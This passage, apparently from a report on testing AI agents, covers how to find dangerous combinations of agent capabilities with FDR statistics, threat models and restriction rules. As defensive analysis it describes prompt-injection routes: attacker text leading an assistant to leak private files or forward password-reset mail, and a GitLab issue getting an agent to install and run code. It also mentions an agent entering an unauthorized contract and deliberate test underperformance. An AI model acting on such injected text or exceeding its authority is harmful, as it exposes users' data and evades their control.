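Supporters of FDR control can accept all this and still keep the number of false findings low. They can screen leniently, so that they discard few dangerous pairs, and then require strong evidence from new data before reporting a finding.

Suppose testers give each of the 780 pairs the usual 2,040 runs and keep every pair with a p-value below 0.20. About 7.3 of the 7.8 dangerous pairs pass, along with 154 harmless ones. The testers then give these 162 pairs the 5,400-run retest at a threshold of 0.001. The table compares this with two single-stage searches.

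| Search | Runs | Dangerous pairs found | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, threshold 0.05 | 1.6 million | 6.2 | 39 |
| One stage, threshold 0.001 | 4.2 million | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Lenient screen, then strict retest | 2.5 million | 6.6 | 0.2 |

The two-stage search needs about 40% fewer runs than the strict single stage and finds nearly as many dangerous pairs. Only about 2% of its findings are false.

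The second stage needs new data because the screen favours lucky results. Among harmless pairs with a p-value below 0.20, a quarter have one below 0.05, so retesting them on the old runs would bring back many false alarms. Automated searches need to keep the two sets of data strictly separate. Sargsyan built and tested a way to run model-written code in an environment without the validation file, so that the code can't read it by accident. Testers should also decide on the second-stage analysis before they see its results.

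Testers can keep the evidence from the first stage by multiplying each pair's e-values from the two stages, as long as the second e-value is valid whatever the first stage showed. They then have to apply e-BH with K set to 780, not 162, because any of the 780 pairs could have looked dangerous in the first stage.

The second stage can't recover a pair that the first stage dropped. Here the first stage drops only 6% of the dangerous pairs, but it would drop about 45% if their interactions were 5 points instead of 10. Error control also doesn't reduce the number of runs the first stage needs. Giving each of the 9,880 triples the same 2,040 runs would take about 20 million runs before any retests.

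## The case for testing only what a threat model singles out

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause which harm, by which steps, using which capabilities. Testers who rely on one start with a harm, work out which capabilities it would require, and test only the combinations that could cause it. Skipping the others avoids most of the work that remains even after false findings are controlled.

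*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) treats safety evaluations as a tool for decision makers. Evaluators first identify the decision, then choose the relevant threat models, work out which capabilities those threats require, and set a threshold above which a capability counts as dangerous. The paper's example is deciding whether to deploy a system that might help software developers with no security expertise attack critical infrastructure. Most combinations of capabilities would not affect such a decision. Even if an agent really is worse at arithmetic when it also has a calendar, nobody would withhold it for that reason.

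### What an even spread costs

Suppose testers can do 100,000 runs, and 8 of the 780 pairs are dangerous, each with the 10-point interaction from the invented table. Spreading the runs evenly gives each pair 128, for a power of only about 11%. The same total could instead give 49 pairs 2,040 runs each, enough for 80% power. The table shows the average results at a threshold of 0.05.

| Pairs tested | Dangerous pairs found | False alarms |
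|---|---|---|
| All 780 | 0.9 | 39 |
| 49 chosen at random | 0.4 | 2 |
| 49 that include two dangerous pairs | 1.6 | 2 |
| 49 that include four dangerous pairs | 3.2 | 2 |

A list that contains just two of the eight dangerous pairs beats the even spread, and it produces far fewer false alarms. But a random list does worse, so the approach depends on threat models picking out dangerous pairs better than chance. Whether they do is an empirical question. The comparison also assumes that each pair gets its own runs. Sharing runs between pairs would make the even spread look better.

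### From a harm to a short list

Suppose the harm is that an outsider uses an office assistant with 40 elements to obtain private information. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), companies usually begin by identifying the most severe outcomes, often by studying past attacks such as the NotPetya malware. They also state their assumptions about the attacker's tools, skills and resources, and decide which vulnerabilities and intentions are in scope. In this example, the attacker can put text where the assistant will read it but has no other access.

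The testers then write the harm as a chain of steps and look for the elements that could perform each one.

| Step | Elements that can perform it |
|---|---|
| 1. The attacker's text reaches the agent | Email inbox, shared calendar, web browser |
| 2. The agent opens private information | File access |
| 3. The agent sends it to the attacker | Outgoing email, web forms |

Only six of the 40 elements appear in the chain, so the number of pairs falls from 780 to 15. Four of these pairs join elements that do the same job, such as the inbox and the browser. Dropping them leaves 11 pairs, 1.4% of the original 780. A complete route needs one element from each step, so there are 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 routes, compared with 9,880 possible triples among all 40 elements.

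In general, if the steps have a₁, a₂, …, aₛ elements, there are a₁ × a₂ × … × aₛ complete routes. The number of pairs that link different steps is the sum of aᵢ × aⱼ over all i < j. The saving shrinks as chains get longer. Five steps with four elements each would leave 160 pairs and 1,024 complete routes.

The testers can save more runs by finding the bottleneck, a step that is hard to get around. Here the bottleneck is step 2, because only file access can perform it. The agent can't leak a file it hasn't opened, so the leak rate can't exceed the rate at which the agent opens private files on an outsider's instructions.

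Three tests are therefore enough to begin with, one for each way the attacker's text can reach the agent. All three should give the agent file access and both ways of sending, because an agent that cannot send a file may not open it. Ruling out an opening rate of 1% or more takes the usual 299 clean runs per test, or 897 in total, compared with 233,220 for all 780 pairs. If the agent opens files in any of the tests, the testers can then measure how often each way of sending completes the leak.

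### What the current documents require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asks companies to reason in much the same way. The European Commission (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, applies only to the most advanced models.

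Signatories must identify the large-scale risks their models create. The list must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, companies develop scenarios and model how the harm could happen. The scenarios also shape the tests. Companies must try at least as hard to draw out a model's capabilities as the attackers in the scenario could, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use.

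The Code defines a source of risk as a factor that might create risk "alone or in combination with other factors". It lists 37 of them: 14 capabilities, 10 behavioural tendencies, and 13 other circumstances, such as access to tools. These form 666 pairs. Companies use their scenarios to narrow them down. The Code requires the number and detail of scenarios to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum number. Providers are still working out what "appropriate" means. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports discussions about how to write realistic scenarios for manipulation, including for AI agents.

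Companies' safety policies also rely on threat models. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about Anthropic's policy, one hope for such policies was that they would lead developers to tie capabilities to threat models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) analyses the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, then defines each critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. When a harm needs several capabilities, this set is a combination in the sense used here.

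Threat models determine what OpenAI measures under both of its frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out OpenAI's own approach to severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in the EU and California.

Some of the resulting thresholds explicitly combine elements. OpenAI's highest cyber tier includes a model that, with added tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. All three conditions must hold, and the first two concern how people use the system, so capability tests alone couldn't show whether it meets the threshold.

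With a threshold, a company also knows what to do with a result. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model that crosses one until it has built sufficient safeguards. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. A list of statistically significant interactions would not lead to a decision in this way without an account of the harm they might cause.

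None of this means that companies test only what their threat models single out. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so it does not support the strict position that nothing else should be tested.

### Harms that the authors did not imagine

A threat model can include only what its writers think of, and step 2 of the office assistant's chain already leaves out the inbox. In the attack that Willison described, the agent forwards password-reset messages from the inbox. That requires only the inbox and outgoing email, so file access is not really a bottleneck. Adding the inbox to step 2 doubles the number of routes from six to twelve, and two of the new routes need only two elements. The 897-run plan would miss all six new routes because it counts only opened files.

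*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the assumptions behind this kind of mistake. One, comprehensive threat modelling, is that evaluators have considered every relevant way a system could cause harm. Another is that only a system that can do the test task can do the dangerous one. If there is an unanticipated way to cause the harm, failure at the test task is no longer good evidence of safety.

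Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the first assumption when the danger is misuse. Evaluators would need good reason to believe that they can find every route that malicious people could find, which is difficult if the attackers work for a government. The assumption is much harder to justify for an AI system that acts on its own, since the system may notice routes that no human has considered. Barnett and Thiergart think it cannot feasibly be justified for future systems of this kind, because nobody can predict when a model will become able to exploit such routes.

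They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. They still favour running the tests, since a dangerous result is informative even if the list is incomplete, but they object to treating clean results as proof of safety. This objection is directly relevant to Google DeepMind's policy, under which a model that reaches none of the capability levels poses an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities that the harmful scenarios require. That inference works only if the scenarios cover the important routes to harm. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for other areas of risk and learns from monitoring after release.

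Other critics object to what companies allow onto the list. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework therefore covers only specific, named and measurable problems. A dangerous combination of capabilities would not qualify if nobody yet knew how to measure it, even if the harm could be severe.

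Supporters of threat modelling can reply that careful work would close many of the gaps. Testers can ask whether each of the 40 elements could perform each of the three steps, instead of listing only the elements that come to mind. They can answer most of these 120 questions without running the agent. They would have found the inbox by asking whether it could expose private information. But they can't find a harm this way if nobody has written a chain for it.

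Like every other method, a covering array depends on a list that somebody wrote, but it doesn't depend on a theory of how the harm would happen. An array for these 40 elements would include a test with both the inbox and outgoing email on, even if nobody suspected that combination. That test would reveal the leak only if it also contained a suitable attack message, and knowing what to write requires some kind of threat model.

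Testers can also set aside resources for dangers they don't yet understand. The Code does this through open-ended testing, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a second list for possible dangers, such as deliberate underperformance on tests, that don't yet qualify for the main one. Testers can also favour the listed combinations in the statistical analysis without excluding the rest.

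### What a published list gives away

If a developer publishes its list, attackers can see what it did not test. Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this concern and would make an exception where publishing would alert malicious people to new routes.

How much an attacker learns depends on what the list contains. Someone who knows which 11 pairs the testers cleared still has 769 left to try, so this narrows the search very little. A detailed account of a route that worked would be much more useful to an attacker, as would knowing that the developer ignored a whole type of harm.

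Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from pointing out that the chain omits the inbox. Current policies are meant to reduce this problem by giving some readers more information than the public gets. Anthropic may redact information that people could use to cause harm, but it discloses that each redaction exists. Its external reviewers see a nearly complete version and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. Under the Code, companies give the EU's AI Office unredacted reports on each model, unless national security law requires redactions.

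### Who decides how long the list is

A developer that writes its own threat models has an incentive to write few of them, because a shorter list takes less work to test and gives the developer fewer reasons to delay a release. Anthropic's first risk report under its revised policy, from February 2026, focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". There are good reasons to concentrate on a few serious risks, but a company that wanted to avoid awkward results could use the same wording.

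Outside checks on these choices are still weak. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI values the added transparency of Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk finds that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

One remedy is for someone other than the developer to set a minimum list of risks to cover. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, it moved persuasion risks to its other policies. The Code requires every signatory to cover harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's governance framework now includes it. Even so, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

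Independent review is another remedy. Anthropic's risk reports must explain how the company chose its threat models, and its external reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. But a full external review is mandatory in only two cases. One is when a report covering a model that can automate AI research leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

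A developer can weaken its tests by adding harmless combinations to the list, because a fixed number of runs is then split among more of them. If 100,000 runs are split evenly among 11 pairs, each pair gets about 9,100 runs, and the power to detect a 10-point interaction is nearly 100%. If the developer adds 189 harmless pairs, each pair gets 500 runs and the power falls to about 28%. The testers are then more likely to miss a dangerous pair that was on the original list, even though the longer list looks more thorough. Reviewers therefore need to see which combinations the developer chose and how many runs each received.

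## Weighting the tests by a threat model instead of excluding the rest

Testers can keep all 780 pairs in the analysis and report any that pass, while requiring less evidence for the pairs listed in the threat model and more for the others. They do this by giving each pair a prior weight, a number set before they see the data. A higher weight lowers the evidence required. The weights average 1, so raising one means lowering others.

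Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, showed how to build such weights into the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

1. Give each hypothesis a weight above zero, so that the weights average 1.
2. Divide each p-value by its weight.
3. Apply the ordinary procedure to the results.

Suppose 13 of an agent's 40 elements appear in its threat models. These 13 form 78 pairs, a tenth of the 780 possible pairs. The testers have 780 units of weight to distribute. They spread half of them evenly over all the pairs, which gives each pair 0.5, and divide the other half among the 78 pairs, which adds 5 to each. Those 78 pairs then have a weight of 5.5 each, and the other 702 have 0.5 each.

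The table shows these weights applied to invented results, with a target FDR of 10%. The limit at rank i is i × 0.10/780. Every p-value outside the table is above 0.01.

| Group | P-value | Weighted p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.00005 | 0.00010 | 0.00013 | yes |
| Favoured | 0.0006 | 0.00011 | 0.00026 | yes |
| Favoured | 0.0011 | 0.00020 | 0.00038 | yes |
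| Other | 0.0002 | 0.00040 | 0.00051 | yes |
| Other | 0.0009 | 0.00180 | 0.00064 | no |

With weights, the testers report four pairs. Without them, they would report only two, with p-values of 0.00005 and 0.0002. Weighting doubles the second p-value to 0.0004, which is above the limit for a first finding, but the favoured findings ranked ahead of that pair raise the limit enough for it to qualify.

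### Exclusion is a weight of zero

A pair can be the first finding only if its p-value is no larger than its weight times 0.10/780. That threshold is 0.000128 without weights, 0.000705 for a favoured pair and 0.000064 for any other pair. The next table shows, for several choices of weights, how many runs give 80% power at the resulting thresholds to detect the 10-point interaction used throughout.

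| Weights (favoured, other) | Runs per favoured pair | Runs per other pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5,670 | 5,670 |
| 5.5 and 0.5 | 4,650 | 6,090 |
| 9.55 and 0.05 | 4,320 | 7,450 |
| 10 and 0 | 4,290 | no number is enough |

A favoured pair with a weight of 5.5 needs 18% fewer runs than it would without weights, and any other pair, with a weight of 0.5, needs 7% more. The increase is small because p-values shrink quickly as runs accumulate. Even a weight of 0.05, which makes the threshold 20 times as strict, requires only 31% more runs.

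The last row shows exclusion, which sets the threshold for the 702 other pairs to zero. Lowering their weight from 0.05 to zero saves about 30 runs on each favoured pair, but the testers can then never report a danger in any of the others, whatever the results.

However, exclusion also spares the testers from running the other 702 tests, while weighting changes how much evidence a finding needs but still requires every test. Testing only the favoured pairs takes about 335,000 runs. Giving every pair 80% power takes 4.6 million runs with weights of 5.5 and 0.5, slightly more than the 4.4 million needed without weights.

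A team that can't do that many runs can give each of the other pairs only 400, which brings the total to about 640,000. With 400 runs per pair, the power to detect a 10-point interaction is below 1%, but a 32-point interaction, like the one Xie and colleagues measured between two agent skills, would be detected more than 95% of the time.

### Why wrong weights do not break the guarantee

Suppose no pair interacts, so any finding is false. The 78 favoured pairs each have a 0.000705 chance of passing the first-finding threshold, which adds up to 0.055 false findings on average. The other 702 each have a 0.000064 chance, which adds up to 0.045. The total is 0.10, the same as 780 equal thresholds would give.

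Wasserman and Roeder (2006), in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, give the general proof for the Bonferroni correction. If pair i is harmless and has weight wᵢ, the chance that it produces a false finding is at most αwᵢ/m, where m is the number of pairs and α is the target. The chance of any false finding is at most the sum of these bounds over the harmless pairs, which cannot exceed α because the weights of all the pairs sum to m. The proof holds whether or not the large weights went to the right pairs.

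A similar sum gives the FDR. With independent p-values, Genovese and colleagues show, it equals

α × (total weight of the harmless pairs) / m.

If eight of the 780 pairs are dangerous, the FDR is 9.4% when the weights favour all eight and 9.9% when they favour none. Good weights therefore reduce the FDR a little, and bad ones can't push it above the 10% target. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes that the control also holds under the kind of positive dependence that overlapping tests can produce.

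### What wrong weights cost

Bad weights do make misses more likely. Suppose every pair gets 5,670 runs, enough for 80% power at the unweighted threshold. Weighting raises the power to 90% for dangerous pairs on the list and lowers it to 75% for other dangerous pairs. On average, testers will find more dangerous pairs with the weights than without them if more than a third of the dangerous pairs are among the 78 on the list. A random list would contain a tenth of them, so a dangerous pair has to be roughly three times as likely as a harmless one to be on the list. Real threat models may or may not be that accurate.

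When power is low, weighting can help even if the list of favoured pairs is less accurate. With only 2,040 runs per pair, the power is 15% without weights. With weights, it is 28% for favoured pairs and 12% for the rest. Weighting then finds more dangerous pairs on average if the list contains more than about 22% of them.

Genovese and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of many settings. They gave the favoured tests 2, 5 or 10 times the weight of the others, and varied the guesses from excellent to completely wrong. Good guesses often raised power substantially, and even completely wrong ones did not reduce it seriously. The researchers suggest smaller ratios for FDR control than for a stricter error control they also studied. The ratio of 11 used here is slightly above the largest they tried, so a cautious team might choose a lower one.

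A short list is also safer than a long one. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, give a formula for two-valued weights. If a fraction ε of the tests are to be B times as heavy as the rest, the weights are

B / (εB + 1 − ε) and 1 / (εB + 1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1 and B = 11, the weights are 5.5 and 0.5. If the testers favour only the 11 pairs from the office assistant's chain and keep B at 11, the weights become 9.6 and 0.88. A favoured pair then needs 24% fewer runs than without weights. The other pairs need only 1.4% more, so little is lost if the list is wrong.

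### When a prior may narrow a search

The guarantee holds only if the testers choose the weights before seeing the outcome data or base them on independent data. If they instead looked at all 780 p-values first, then gave the smallest one a weight of 780 and the others zero, the weights would still average 1, but the threshold for the chosen pair would be 0.10. Among 780 harmless pairs, the smallest p-value will almost certainly be below that, so the testers would nearly always report a false finding. Roeder and Wasserman warn that milder tuning, such as choosing ε and B to maximize the number of discoveries, can also inflate the error rate, although it did little damage in their simulations. Depositing the weights with an outside reviewer before the first run would let others check that they were not tuned to the results.

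The testers' claims should also cover only the hypotheses they tested. If they exclude 702 pairs and control the FDR at 10% among the remaining 78, that rate applies only to those 78, and a lack of findings among them gives no information about the excluded pairs. Similarly, an analysis of all 780 pairs doesn't cover the 9,880 triples. Among the tested pairs, a negative result is weaker evidence of safety for a pair with a low weight, because the test had less power to detect a danger. Readers therefore need to know each pair's weight and number of runs.

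Every weight should also stay above a stated floor. Roeder and Wasserman set one by mixing each weight they estimate from data with a small share, 1% or 5%, of the average weight. The third row of the runs table shows the exclusion weights after the same mixing, at 5%. Without a floor, a self-interested developer who expects an embarrassing result from one pair could give it a weight near zero, and the formal guarantee would still hold. With a floor of 0.5, the developer could raise the number of runs that pair needs by at most 7%.

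A prior that meets these conditions is legitimate but not necessarily accurate. A team could meet all of them with random weights and would only lose some statistical power.

### Learning the weights from data

Testers who don't trust their guesses can estimate the weights from the test results, as long as no pair's result influences its own weight. Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, do this by splitting the hypotheses into independent groups called folds. They use a covariate, a known feature of each test that may predict where the real effects are but must be independent of the p-value when there is no effect. For each fold, they use the other folds to learn how the covariate relates to small p-values, then set the fold's weights accordingly, keeping their average at 1.

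They applied the method to about 16 billion tests of whether genetic variants affect chemical marks elsewhere on the same chromosome. The covariate was the distance between the variant and the mark, since nearby effects are more plausible. Each of two chromosomes served as a fold. The learned weights more than doubled the number of discoveries compared with the unweighted version of the same procedure. At very large distances, the learned threshold fell to zero, which excluded those tests entirely. Learned weights therefore need a minimum above zero, just as weights set by experts do.

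Learned weights also need more care than fixed ones. Ignatiadis and Huber found a counterexample in which cross-weighting with ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg fails to control the FDR. In their fix, testers set a cutoff in advance, the learning step is not given the exact value of any p-value below it, and testers can't report any result with a p-value above it. This version requires independent tests. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure doesn't need this fix and allows any dependence between tests within a fold, but the folds must still be independent of each other.

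For pairs of AI elements, one possible covariate is the size of the two main effects. Testers would then use heredity to weight pairs instead of to decide which ones to skip. In a balanced factorial experiment with equal noise in every setting, the estimates of main effects and interactions are uncorrelated. Harm rates have unequal noise, so the required independence would hold only roughly unless the main effects were estimated from separate runs.

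Independent folds are harder to get. Testers who reuse runs across pairs could divide the 40 elements into two groups of 20. Each group contains 190 pairs, but the other 400 pairs fit into neither fold because they take one element from each group. The two folds would also need separate baseline runs. Giving every pair its own runs solves both problems but takes nearly four times as many runs.

### Weights and e-values

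Weights can also be learned from a pilot study. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) uses an e-value from independent data as the weight for each hypothesis. These weights don't have to average 1. A harmless pair's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the harmless pairs' weights add up to at most m on average, which is enough for the Bonferroni proof.

Suppose a pilot gives one pair an e-value of 20. Its first-finding threshold in the main study rises from 0.000128 to 0.00256, without lowering the threshold for any other pair. However, a pair with a clean pilot may get an e-value far below 1, which makes it much harder to report. An expert's hunch can't replace the pilot, because nothing keeps the average hunch about harmless pairs at or below 1, so weights based on opinion must still add up to a fixed total.

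Fixed weights also work with the e-BH procedure. The testers multiply each e-value by its weight and proceed as before. The earlier proof still holds under any dependence because the weights add up to the number of hypotheses. For 780 pairs and a 10% target, a first finding needs an e-value of 7,800 without weights. With weights, it needs about 1,420 if the pair is favoured and 15,600 if it is not. The e-value of a real effect grows roughly exponentially with the number of runs, so a favoured pair needs about 19% fewer runs than it would without weights, and any other pair needs about 8% more. The percentages are nearly the same for p-values.

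### Likelihood and severity

A threat model covers both how likely a pair is to be dangerous and how bad the harm would be. Statisticians have separate weights for each, and those described so far express likelihood. As Genovese and colleagues explain, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed weights in 1997 that measure how much a false finding matters. With these weights, testers compare every p-value with the same threshold but count important findings more heavily when they calculate the share of findings that are false.

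Weights can change which results testers report. Suppose a pair linked to a severe harm has a p-value of 0.0006, a pair linked to a minor harm has a p-value of 0.0007, and no other p-values are small. Without weights, the testers report neither pair. If the first pair has a likelihood weight of 5.5 and the second has a weight of 0.5, they report only the first.

Now suppose 5.5 and 0.5 are severity weights. The limit is the total severity of the findings times 0.10/780. The two findings have a total severity of 6, so the limit is 0.00077 and both qualify. If the minor finding is false, it accounts for half the findings but only 8% of the total severity. One well-supported severe finding can therefore cause doubtful minor ones to qualify. That may be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about severe harms, but a reader who sees only "FDR of 10%" would misunderstand what the 10% measures.

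Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2017), in *A unified treatment of multiple testing with prior knowledge using the p-filter*, let each hypothesis have both weights, as long as the product of the two averages 1 across hypotheses. Because the weights are separate, a reviewer can dispute that a leak is likely without disputing that it would be serious.

Their method, the p-filter, can also control the FDR for individual hypotheses and for groups of them at the same time, and the groups can overlap. This would suit pairs of elements, because each element belongs to 39 pairs and a developer may respond to a finding by removing a whole tool. If testers treated each element's 39 pairs as a group, they could limit the share of false findings among the elements they implicate as well as among the pairs. Controlling both can reduce power, especially if real dangers don't cluster by element.

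Severity weights still account for the consequences of false findings, but not of misses. A tester who fears missing a severe harm can instead raise its likelihood weight, even if the harm is improbable. The guarantee still holds as long as the weights average 1. But the weight then reflects the testers' priorities rather than how likely the harm is, and they should say so.

### Turning expert judgement into weights

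The simplest way to turn expert probabilities into weights is to divide each one by the average probability. If experts give each of the 78 favoured pairs a 4.4% chance of being dangerous and each of the other 702 pairs 0.4%, the average is 0.8% and the weights are again 5.5 and 0.5. Experts who exaggerated every danger tenfold would produce the same weights, so only their relative judgements matter. If experts disagree, testers can average their weights for each pair, and the mean weight across all pairs will still be 1. For example, averaging the weights of an expert who would exclude the 702 pairs (10 and 0) with those of an expert who has no opinion (1 and 1) also gives 5.5 and 0.5.

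Probabilities alone don't give the best weights, however. Roeder and Wasserman show that the ideal weight depends on how large the effect would be. Extra weight helps most with medium-sized interactions, because a very large one will pass almost any threshold and a tiny one will fail even a lenient one. Experts would therefore have to judge how strongly a pair interacts as well as whether it does. In *Optimal weighting for false discovery rate control*, Roquain and van de Wiel (2008) describe a procedure and prove that it is more powerful than any weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

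Ranking pairs may be easier than assigning them numbers. *Optimal Covariate Weighting Increases Discoveries in High-throughput Biology* (2022) describes how to calculate weights from a ranking, and claims up to ten times the power when power is low. The method requires knowing how rank relates to the true size of an effect. Geneticists may be able to estimate that from earlier studies, but AI testers have few comparable records.

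Testers also can't use weighted findings to show that the experts were right. Roeder and Wasserman describe a study of nicotine dependence that covered 3,713 genetic variants. The researchers gave variants in one group of receptor genes ten times the weight of the others. That group made up 15% of the variants but 78% of the 39 findings. This is not strong evidence for the weights, because if no variant had any effect, the weights alone would put about 64% of the false alarms in that group. The study also allowed an FDR of 40%. A fair check would compare the unweighted p-values in the two groups.

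None of the AI evaluations described in earlier sections derives weights from a threat model or expert probabilities, although others may have done so. Madras and colleagues, whose search for model behaviours uses the most similar statistical methods, weight every hypothesis equally. The published examples of weighting in this section come mainly from genetics, where researchers can draw on earlier studies and test thousands of variants on the same samples.

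## The case for restricting combinations instead of testing them

No matter how testers weight their hypotheses, they cannot run enough tests to show directly that all 1.1 trillion sets that can be formed from 40 elements are safe. Some researchers and companies therefore want to limit which elements an agent can have at the same time, so that fewer combinations can occur.

### What a finite set of tests can certify

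In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when tests on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They reach opposite conclusions for claims about averages and claims about every case.

Suppose testers want to know the average harm rate in each of m environments, to within a margin of ε. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of runs grows in proportion to m/ε². If they overlap, one shared set of runs can serve them all. Apart from constant factors, the number needed is

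(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the accepted chance of error. V measures how far the environments differ from the best single source of test cases, and is zero if they are all identical.

In the 40-element example, suppose each environment has one of the 780 pairs switched on and the other 38 elements set on or off at random. If testers set all 40 elements at random, a quarter of their runs will contain any given pair, and 1 + V is at most 4. Testing each pair separately would replace the 4 with 780. If the environments are instead based on the 3.8 million sets of six elements, 1 + V is still at most 64. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, but it applies only to averages, which can obscure a harm that occurs only with an unusual setting of the other elements.

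For claims about every case, Wu and colleagues prove a negative result. Suppose harm depends on n on/off elements, and testers want to know how many of the 2ⁿ settings are harmful, to within M. For large n, no method that makes at most T tests can guarantee a correct answer with a probability of two thirds if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻².

With n = 40 and M = 1,000, this rules out any plan with up to 137 million tests.

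The proof compares an agent that never causes harm with one that causes harm only in a single block of 2M + 1 neighbouring settings, which could be anywhere. With so few tests, there is at least a 75% chance that they all miss the block. The testers then see no harm from either agent, so any estimate they give will be off by more than M for one of them.

The result assumes that testers see only the agent's behaviour and know of no useful relationship between tested and untested settings. Wu and colleagues describe an exception for functions that check whether an odd number of certain inputs are on. An incorrect function of this kind is wrong on exactly half of all combinations of inputs, so a few random tests will expose it.

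Harms that need only a few elements are also easier to find than the block in the proof. A harm that occurs whenever six particular elements are present affects one setting in 64. The block, with 2,001 settings, is about as rare as a harm that requires 29 of the 40 elements to be set in one particular way. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to testing small combinations if real harms need only a few elements. But testers who want to claim that every combination is safe have to justify that assumption, unless the agent can never have more than a few elements at once.

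### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Checking each component separately doesn't solve the problem either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents capabilities as nodes, with rules for how one capability, or several jointly, can make others possible. An agent can reach the capabilities it starts with, plus any added by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if this final set contains no forbidden capability.

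The proof uses only three nodes and one rule, which the file leak example illustrates. Let u₁ be reading private files, u₂ be sending data out, and f be leaking a file, which is forbidden. The rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the two agents can reach f by working together.

This proves that a system can be unsafe even if every component passes its own check. It doesn't show how often this happens, which is why Wang and colleagues call it an existence proof. Spera, who works for the company Minerva CQ and reports a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of the phenomenon. He also found joint requirements, where one step needs several others, in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from two benchmarks. These were not safety incidents.

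In Spera's model, adding a capability never blocks another one, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. This favours restriction, because removing a capability can never make an agent more dangerous. It also means that every unsafe set can be identified from a list of the smallest ones, those that become safe if any one capability is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a set on the list.

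But the list can be very long. If a harm takes 20 steps and each step has its own two elements that can perform it, the 40 elements form about a million smallest unsafe sets. Checking whether a given set belongs on the list only requires running the procedure once for the full set and once with each element removed, so Spera's claim that this check is computationally hard appears to be mistaken.

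Real agents can also violate the assumption that subsets of safe sets are safe. Removing an approval step can make an agent more dangerous, and the payment agent described earlier would overpay without its converter. Developers therefore need to keep safeguards when they remove other elements, and test the agent that remains.

### Ways to restrict combinations

Least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security, means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and might try to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to enter into a new contract. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to what its task requires and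 requiring independent approval for anything more. Instructions to the model are not enough, because the controls should work even if the agent is mistaken or manipulated.

Another approach is to keep certain capabilities out of the same session. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe two skills that had each passed a marketplace's security review. One inspects projects on GitLab, a site for hosting software, and the other installs and runs projects. An attacker can post a public issue on GitLab that leads an agent with both skills to install a project of the attacker's choice and run it on the user's machine. Li and colleagues suggest preventing the agent from seeing both skills at once, or advising users not to install them together.

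Software can also check each new tool against those already installed. Wang and colleagues built a checker that looks for ten forbidden sets of capabilities and takes less than a millisecond per installation. OpenAI advises companies to review capabilities alone and in combination, and to repeat the review when a tool changes. For example, an update might let a read-only connector write data.

The simplest rules forbid a few broad properties from occurring together. Willison had warned users in June 2025 never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lets an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

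- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties has to work under supervision, such as human approval. An email assistant could comply by reading messages only from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by asking a person to approve messages to unfamiliar recipients. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

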